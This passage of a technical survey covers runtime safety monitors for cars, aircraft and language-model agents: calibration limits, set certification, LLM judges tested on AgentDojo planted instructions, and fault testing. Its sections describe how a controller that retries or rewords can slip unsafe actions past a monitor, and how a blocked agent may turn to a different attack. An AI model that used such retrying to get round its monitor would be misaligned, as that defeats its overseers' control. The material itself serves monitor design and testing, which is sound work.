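Suppose the probability of at least one miss over 10,000 steps may be at most 0.001. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes, so this limit still allows roughly one miss in 278 hours of operation. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each step, even if the misses are correlated. Dividing the limit equally among the steps allows a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ per step.

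Conformal calibration can guarantee a miss rate of ε without blocking everything only if n + 1 is at least 1/ε, where n is the number of dangerous cases used for calibration. A miss rate of 10⁻⁷ therefore requires about ten million dangerous cases. Luo and colleagues prove that any method based only on the ranking of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With 30 dangerous cases and a permitted miss rate of 1 percent, at least 69 percent of safe situations would trigger an alarm.

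Ray also calibrates on whole runs, which removes the division by 10,000. The calibration then needs 999 complete runs that are exchangeable with future ones. Those runs still contain about ten million recorded steps, but few of those steps have to be dangerous.

With the result by Feldman and colleagues, the designer can calculate the total risk by multiplying the fraction of runs that become dangerous by the monitor's miss rate on those runs. If 1 run in 100 becomes dangerous and the monitor misses 10 percent of those, the total risk is 0.001. Nine dangerous runs are enough to calibrate a miss rate of 10 percent, but at 1 in 100, collecting them takes about 900 runs. The figure of 1 in 100 describes one particular controller, so the designer has to measure it again after retraining the controller.

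### When the controller can try again

These calculations assume that the controller makes one proposal at a time and accepts the monitor's answer. Language-model planners often generate several candidates or try again after a rejection. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint with proofs but no experiments, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how this affects the miss rate.

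In one example, every candidate is dangerous, and the monitor tests each one with an independent noisy measurement that wrongly passes it 5 percent of the time. The controller, which need not be malicious, submits candidates until one passes. The probability that a dangerous action gets through within k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 40 percent for 10 tries and 92 percent for 50.

How much retrying raises the chance of a miss depends on how the tests' errors are related. If one faulty reading makes all the tests fail together, retrying doesn't raise it at all. If the errors never coincide, 20 tries make a miss certain. A designer who allows at most ten tries can use the union bound and calibrate each test to a miss rate of 0.5 percent, which requires at least 199 dangerous cases instead of 19.

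As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose certifying a whole set of actions at once. Before considering any proposed action, the monitor works out which actions are safe in every state consistent with its measurements. The error rate is then the probability that this set contains an unsafe action. A controller can get an unsafe action through only if the set contains one, and a controller that knew the true state could pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained one. The error rate therefore equals the highest probability, over all controllers, that an unsafe action gets through.

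For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, suppose the designer has shown that, with probability 0.999, no gap measurement during the trip is off by more than 0.5 m. If that bound holds, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a measured gap of 43 m has a true gap of at least 42.5 m. The monitor permits any acceleration from −5 to 1.2 m/s², because the car can still stop in time if it starts braking a tenth of a second later. However many commands the controller submits, an unsafe one can pass only if a measurement is off by more than 0.5 m.

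The guarantee assumes that the controller cannot bypass the monitor. Every action that takes effect must either belong to the certified set or come from the fallback, and the controller must have no other route to the actuators and no way to enlarge the set. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence would be a bypass, because the controller could always report high confidence.

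Over a whole run, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of three risks: that the true state ever lies outside the estimated range, that the monitor computes the set incorrectly, and that the safety proof for the system and its fallback does not apply. Computing the set exactly eliminates the second risk, so Wan and colleagues recommend using statistics only for the state estimate. They also warn against combining separate estimates carelessly. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95 percent interval, the probability that all 13 intervals are correct is only 51 percent. The estimated range must also be reliable for every controller. Calibrating it on one controller's runs does not ensure this, because another controller may steer the system into states where the sensors perform worse.

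Set certification is hard to apply to text. If a fixed judge misses some violating e-mails, the set it permits contains unsafe ones, and the judge offers no protection against a controller that keeps rewording until it finds an e-mail the judge misses. A designer can instead certify a narrower set, such as messages built from approved templates.

### Two states the sensors cannot separate

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor with imperfect sensors. Take two possible states and an action that is safe in the first but unsafe in the second, such as driving on when the road is clear or when a stopped car blocks it. Let

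- α be the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe action when the road is blocked,
- β be the probability that it refuses to let the car drive on when the road is clear, and
- δ be the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any event the monitor can observe.

If δ is 0, the readings look the same in both states. If it is 1, they always tell the states apart. The theorem is

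α + β + δ ≥ 1.

On a clear road, the monitor permits driving on with probability 1 − β. On a blocked road, its readings can lower that probability by at most δ, so it still permits driving on with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Permitting driving on a blocked road is a miss, so α must be at least 1 − β − δ.

Suppose a radar returns an echo with probability 0.9 if the road is blocked and 0.2 if it is clear, so δ = 0.7. A monitor that allows driving only when there is no echo has a miss risk of 0.1 and refuses needlessly with probability 0.2. These two errors sum to 0.3, which equals 1 − δ, the smallest sum any monitor can achieve for this δ.

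The bound on β is often too low when the miss risk α has to be very small. For α = 0.01, the bound is 0.29. But this radar gives no echo on a blocked road 10 percent of the time, so to keep the miss risk at 0.01, the monitor can allow driving in only a tenth of the cases without an echo. It then refuses on 92 percent of clear roads. If the monitor takes a second, independent radar reading and allows driving only when neither shows an echo, the miss risk is still 0.01, but it refuses on only 36 percent of clear roads. Repeating the measurement does not help if each reading is equally likely whether the road is blocked or clear, for example because the stopped car is behind a bend.

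Such a system can still be safe despite the theorem. The designer may be able to rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by closing the road to other traffic. The monitor can also choose an action that is safe in both states, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance, or hand over to the fallback.

### Language models as judges

Some rules for software agents depend on what a text means, so developers often have a language model score each proposed action. Ray tested 23 such judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.5, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The instructions included 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might plant in a text the agent reads. For a randomly drawn pair with one instruction of each kind, the attacker's goal got the higher score 66 to 86 percent of the time, depending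 on the judge, with ties counted as half. Larger models were not consistently better.

Ray calibrated each judge on half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 attacker goals. At a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, k was 0, so all 23 judges had to block everything. At 10 percent, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, missed 1 percent of the attacker goals but blocked 78 percent of the user requests. These figures reflect the small dataset more than how good a judge can be. The judges also saw only the instruction, not the agent's earlier steps.

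A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it receives. In another test, Ray built 123 pairs in which the agent proposed the same action, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders, in the other. A judge given only the action could not have told the two versions apart. Given the context as well, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored the two versions equally in the other 108.

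A product's error rates on the relevant actions have to be measured, because they can't be inferred from its label. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85 percent of the violations in a small set that Ray wrote, but only 54 percent of the attacker goals from AgentDojo. It falsely blocked about 10 percent of the harmless items in both sets.

### Blocking changes what happens next

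All of these rates come from fixed lists of cases. In operation, an agent whose action is blocked proposes another, which may be more dangerous than the listed cases.

Ray gives a two-step model of this effect. The first proposal gets a high score 40 percent of the time, and 80 percent of those proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20 percent of them are violations. The monitor blocks high-scoring proposals. On a fixed list of proposals, a violation would get through in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent of runs. But after a block the agent tries again, and its second proposal always gets a low score, although 60 percent of these proposals are violations. That adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent, so a violation gets through in 36 percent of runs. Without a monitor, a violation would get through in 44 percent.

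A monitor that remembers the first block can also refuse the second proposal, which brings the figure back to 12 percent. The problem could not have appeared in any recording made without the monitor, because the second proposal occurs only after a block. Ray proves this in general by constructing two systems that behave identically until the monitor intervenes but need different amounts of blocking afterwards.

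Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, 949 times under each condition:

| | No monitor | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Runs in which the planted instruction succeeded | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| User's task completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict monitor clearly worked, but it also prevented useful work. In the 560 office tasks, it blocked 85 percent of the calls and reduced completed tasks from 26 to 16 percent, even though no planted instruction succeeded there without a monitor. The lenient monitor's effect could be due to chance. Gemma 2 9B, which had done fairly well on the fixed list, made no significant difference at any of three thresholds on two groups of tasks.

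In a repetition with 389 matched pairs of runs, the planted instruction succeeded only without the strict monitor in 34 pairs and only with it in 5. Ray takes the 5 pairs as proof that blocking can lead an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of the 5 may be random variation, because the agent did not behave identically when rerun. Without a monitor, the number of successes on these tasks fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments.

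A designer should therefore measure the error rates with the monitor switched on, and measure them again after changing the threshold. One exception is the guarantee by Feldman and colleagues, which concerns runs that become unsafe without any alert. The monitor does not influence a run before the first alert, so the guarantee still holds if that alert ends the run or hands control to the fallback permanently. It does not cover what happens after the controller takes over again.

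### Statistical or worst-case guarantees

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that systems with learned components cannot realistically be guaranteed safe in every case, even within stated limits. They contrast a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers establish a definite boundary and stay inside it, with a "probabilistic" view, in which they measure how likely failures are. They think the binary view mainly suits simple, predictable systems, because modern networks are too large to verify, their failures are easy to find, and nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street. They accept that a statistical guarantee is weaker, but consider it the strongest achievable in practice.

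The argument is convincing for a network that recognises pedestrians, since nobody can put an upper limit on its error. It is less convincing for a network that only chooses the acceleration, because a guard with a proven braking rule needs statistics only if the speed or the gap is estimated.

Worst-case guarantees are also practical because they hold for any controller and any number of retries, and they need no data on past accidents. Their weakness is that they hold only within their stated limits. A proof that assumes braking at 5 m/s² does not establish how often a road will be too icy for that, which is again a matter of probability. Wan and colleagues explicitly include this risk in their total, which makes it harder to overlook.

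For software agents, the acceptable miss rate can differ from rule to rule. A spending cap needs only exact arithmetic, so there is no reason to accept any misses, but a rule about personal data needs a calibrated judge. An exact rule can still limit the harm from the judge's errors. If the judge misses each violating draft with a probability of at most 5 percent, a counter that halts the agent after three rejected drafts keeps the probability that a violating draft gets through to at most 15 percent, no matter how the errors are correlated.

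## Testing the monitor and its timing

A braking rule can be correct even if the program that evaluates it contains a typing error, runs too late or has crashed. A reviewer therefore has to examine the finished program on the computer that will run it, as well as the proof.

### Comparing the code with the formula

Some tools, such as VeriPhy, generate the monitor's machine code together with a proof. For handwritten code, a solver can search for a combination of readings and a command that the code permits but the proved formula forbids. If the code is too complicated for the solver, a tester can implement the formula again in slow, exact arithmetic and compare both versions on the same inputs.

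For each speed, the tester should try gaps just above and just below the limit, because random tests can easily miss a small error. For example, the car with 5 m/s² brakes, a check every 0.1 s and a controller that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² needs a gap of 42.814 m at 20 m/s. If the programmer forgot the term AT²/2, the extra distance the car covers because it speeds up during the cycle, the code would require only 42.804 m. A test at 20 m/s with a gap of 42.81 m would reveal the error. If the tester instead picks speeds from 0 to 40 m/s and gaps from 0 to 200 m at random, only about one test in 20,000 falls into the 1 cm strip where the correct and faulty versions give different results.

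*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) shows how much the size of such regions varies. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and each program ran on a million random inputs. To map where a faulty program gave wrong answers, the researchers varied two inputs and kept the rest fixed, using grid points 0.2 apart for one fault and a millionth apart for another. Every answer inside each region was wrong, but an input just outside it did not reveal the fault.

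### Rounding and missing readings

Rounding must never turn a refusal into a permission. For the car, the monitor can round the needed gap up and the measured gap down. Counters need more care because rounding can stop them from increasing. Suppose a payment monitor keeps its running total as a 32-bit floating-point number. This format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216, but adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. If the agent pays one unit at a time, the total never reaches a cap of 20 million. Integer arithmetic with an overflow check avoids this.

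A failed sensor may deliver the special value NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, both "gap < needed" and "gap ≥ needed" are false if the gap is NaN. A monitor that brakes only if "gap < needed" would therefore let the car drive on, whereas one that permits the command only if "gap ≥ needed" would brake. The two versions are equivalent for real numbers, so a proof about real numbers cannot reveal the difference.

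### The slowest cycle

The monitor has to finish in time in its slowest cycle. The longest time a tester has measured is only a lower limit, because some untested input may take longer. Static timing analysis calculates an upper limit from the machine code and a model of the processor. It needs a maximum number of repetitions for every loop, so a monitor that searches its records must limit how many it keeps. (Solver calls need a time limit for the same reason.)

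Other programs on the same computer can also delay the monitor. A check that takes at most 30 ms will miss a 100 ms deadline if a more urgent task first occupies the processor for 80 ms. *CPS Engineering* (Ledinot, 2021) describes how safety-critical control is moving to virtualised platforms, where software assigns shared computers and networks to programs as needed. This adds new sources of timing variation. Measurements on an idle test machine are a poor guide to timing on such a platform, so the tester should run the monitor under the heaviest load the platform may carry, with full record tables and states near the edge of the recoverable set.

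The tester should measure response time from when the sensor takes its reading to when the actuator responds. A reading that waits 50 ms in a queue is out of date even if the monitor then processes it in only 1 ms. The tester should also force the monitor to miss its deadline and confirm that the fallback takes over.

### A monitor that stops answering

The actuator should execute a command only with a fresh permit from the monitor, so that a monitor crash has the same effect as a refusal. If the actuator instead executes every command the monitor doesn't block, a crashed monitor lets every command through.

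A watchdog timer can enforce this by counting down and triggering the fallback unless the monitor resets it in time. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, a handbook chapter, treats watchdog timers as a hardware technique. Separate hardware matters here because a crash could otherwise stop both the monitor and the watchdog. The monitor should reset the timer only after completing a check, because a separate part of the program may keep sending resets after the check has frozen. The designer also has to include the watchdog's waiting time when calculating the trigger set.

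A computer can also keep running but fail to deliver its commands. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes an Airbus A340 that lost engine power on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 because the tanks supplying the engines had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the chosen computer calculated the right commands but could not put them on the data bus, so they never reached the pumps. The backup systems did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

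Checking each computer against its detailed requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong. Rushby proposes monitoring the effect, for example with a rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour or that the tanks feeding the engines must hold a minimum amount of fuel. A tester can recreate this kind of failure by disconnecting a computer's output while leaving the computer on.

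### Injecting faults

Code that handles faults rarely runs in normal operation, so its own errors can remain hidden. *An End-to-end Approach for the Automatic Derivation* (2009) cites a list of known defects in Intel's Core processors. Most concerned exceptions and other fault-detection hardware, and many of the suggested workarounds were to switch the detection off.

In fault injection, the tester causes faults deliberately and records what the monitor does:

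| Fault | How to cause it | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last reading with its old time stamp | The monitor rejects the reading and the fallback starts |
| Lost connection | Cut the link from the monitor to the actuator | The fallback starts within the watchdog's limit |
| Corrupted memory | Flip one bit in the monitor's stored data | The monitor detects the change or refuses more than necessary |
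| Unsafe controller | Always propose the most dangerous command | No violation occurs |

The tester should inject each fault at many moments, including just after the monitor has permitted a command at the edge of the trigger set, when the fallback has the least room to keep the system safe. Repeating every run without the fault shows how often the monitor intervenes needlessly.

Needless interventions can be dangerous. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that the display system's built-in check treated as implausible, so the system reset itself and the screens went blank. The reading was correct, and as Rushby points out, losing the instruments at that moment put the recovery at risk. The tests should therefore include extreme but genuine readings, and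 the tester should check what the fallback does if it is triggered when nothing is wrong.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Random simulations rarely reach the worst case, so testers search for it with an optimiser. It varies the starting state, the controller's commands, the disturbances and the sensor errors to lower a score computed by a simulator, such as the robustness of the safety formula. If the score falls below zero while all of these inputs are within their stated limits, the monitor or its proof contains an error. Searches beyond those limits show how much margin is left.

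Tests should score each run by its distance to the edge of the recoverable set rather than to the safety limit. In the earlier example, x' = 1.2x + u, x must stay between −8 and 8, and the fallback can recover only from x up to 5. Suppose the monitor trips above a reading of 3.75, but its designer forgot that the sensor can be off by 0.2. The true value may then be 3.9 while the monitor reads 3.7. One full push from the controller takes x to 5.18, where the fallback can no longer recover. Ten steps later x is still only 6.11, and the violation comes after 16 steps, so a short simulation scored by the distance to 8 would pass. Scoring by the distance to 5 exposes the error as soon as x reaches 5.18.

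### What a test without failures supports

Suppose a system completes n runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per run is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a limit known as the rule of three. After 3,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.1 percent. If one violation occurs, the tester needs about 4,750 runs in total to support the same limit.

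The runs have to be independent and resemble actual use. Repeating 30 routes a hundred times each does not give 3,000 independent runs. A search for failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate either, because the optimiser is designed to pick unusual conditions. If the engineers change the program after a failure, they have to start the count again.

A low violation rate may also be due to the controller. If only 30 of the 3,000 runs became dangerous, the monitor had only 30 chances to fail. Thirty successes show only that its miss rate is below about 10 percent, and that is the relevant figure if a less careful controller is installed.

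Testing alone cannot establish that a failure rate is very low. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying one aircraft.

### When programmers write their own checks

Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, tested how well people write runtime checks by hand. They used programs for the same aerospace task as in Knight's report. Twenty-four programmers, working separately, first wrote checks from the specification alone. Each then received an existing program and added checks after reading its code. The researchers ran the programs and compared the checks with voting, which reveals an error when versions of a program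 give different results.

The programmers differed greatly in how many errors their checks caught. Checks based only on the specification were less effective than a combination of these and checks based on the code. Some checks were in the wrong place and so missed errors they could have caught, and many reported errors that did not exist. Yet the checks also found faults that voting among 28 versions of the program had missed on a million random inputs. Voting compares only final results, whereas a check inside the program can examine intermediate values.

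These results support deriving a detector from the specification by calculation instead of relying on a programmer's judgement. They also suggest that several people should review a handwritten monitor, since one reviewer may catch much less than another.

### The record of Auto GCAS

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is one of the few fail-safe monitors with years of published results. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Neither page is dated, so the total may now be higher.

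AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The saves alone cannot confirm the 98 percent figure. Even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the system works at least 78 percent of the time. Confirming 98 percent at the same confidence level would take 149 successes in a row. A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent.

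It also doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly. The F-16's older system only warned the pilot, and according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, it gave false alarms and usually warned late. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how engineers later adjusted the new system's flight-path predictions, recoveries and altitude margins to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unnecessary activations. Better predictions can do both, but a larger altitude margin alone would cause more needless pull-ups.

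According to AFRL, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. Errors in either limit its accuracy. It does not prevent collisions between aircraft, and the Air Force has developed a separate system for that.

### Failures that controller and monitor share

A monitor helps little if the fault that causes the controller to give a dangerous command also causes the monitor to miss it. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 such command in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through in 1 run in 100,000. But if a tenth of the dangerous commands result from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. Improving the monitor's formula can hardly reduce that rate.

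On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because of bad sensor data. According to Rushby, the aircraft's motion-sensing unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. A monitor using data from the same unit would have checked the autopilot's commands against an incorrect estimate of the aircraft's state.

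Rushby suggests switching to another source of data in such a case. He argues that even an identical unit with identical software may work, because its sensors and stored values differ slightly. Writing the software twice helps less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether the 27 student programs failed independently and found that several failed on the same input much more often than independence would explain.

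Ledinot warns that virtualisation multiplies single points of failure where engineers used to install physically separate backups. If the controller and the monitor run on the same machine, one power failure can stop both.

The shared component can also be a model. If the engineers use the same wrong figure for the brakes to train the controller, derive the braking rule and run their simulations, every test can pass even though the real car could not stop in time. At least some tests need real brakes, or a simulator that another team built from separate measurements.

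### What aviation standards ask for

ASTM International's standard practice F3269, revised in 2021, covers runtime monitors for aircraft functions, including learned ones, that are too complex for conventional certification methods. The design is essentially Simplex, with one or more recovery functions as fallbacks. The components that guard the complex function need the usual level of assurance, even though the function itself does not.

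In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. It also asks them to monitor during operation whether the inputs stay within those conditions and the outputs within their performance limits. A conventional backup is one way to deal with the remaining risk. Input monitoring detects unfamiliar situations, which are not always the dangerous ones, so a designer still needs a separate check of the safety requirement.

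### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Has someone compared the code with the proved formula, including inputs just on either side of every limit?
2. Do rounding, overflow and missing readings lead only to refusals?
3. Is there an upper limit on the time from sensor reading to actuator response under full load, and does it fit the control period?
4. Does the fallback start in time if the monitor crashes, freezes or loses its connection?
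5. Did the tests include faults at the worst moment, extreme but genuine readings, and a search for failures?
6. How many independent runs support each claimed rate, and how many of them gave the monitor something to stop?
7. Which sensors, computers, power supplies and models do the controller, the monitor and the tests have in common?
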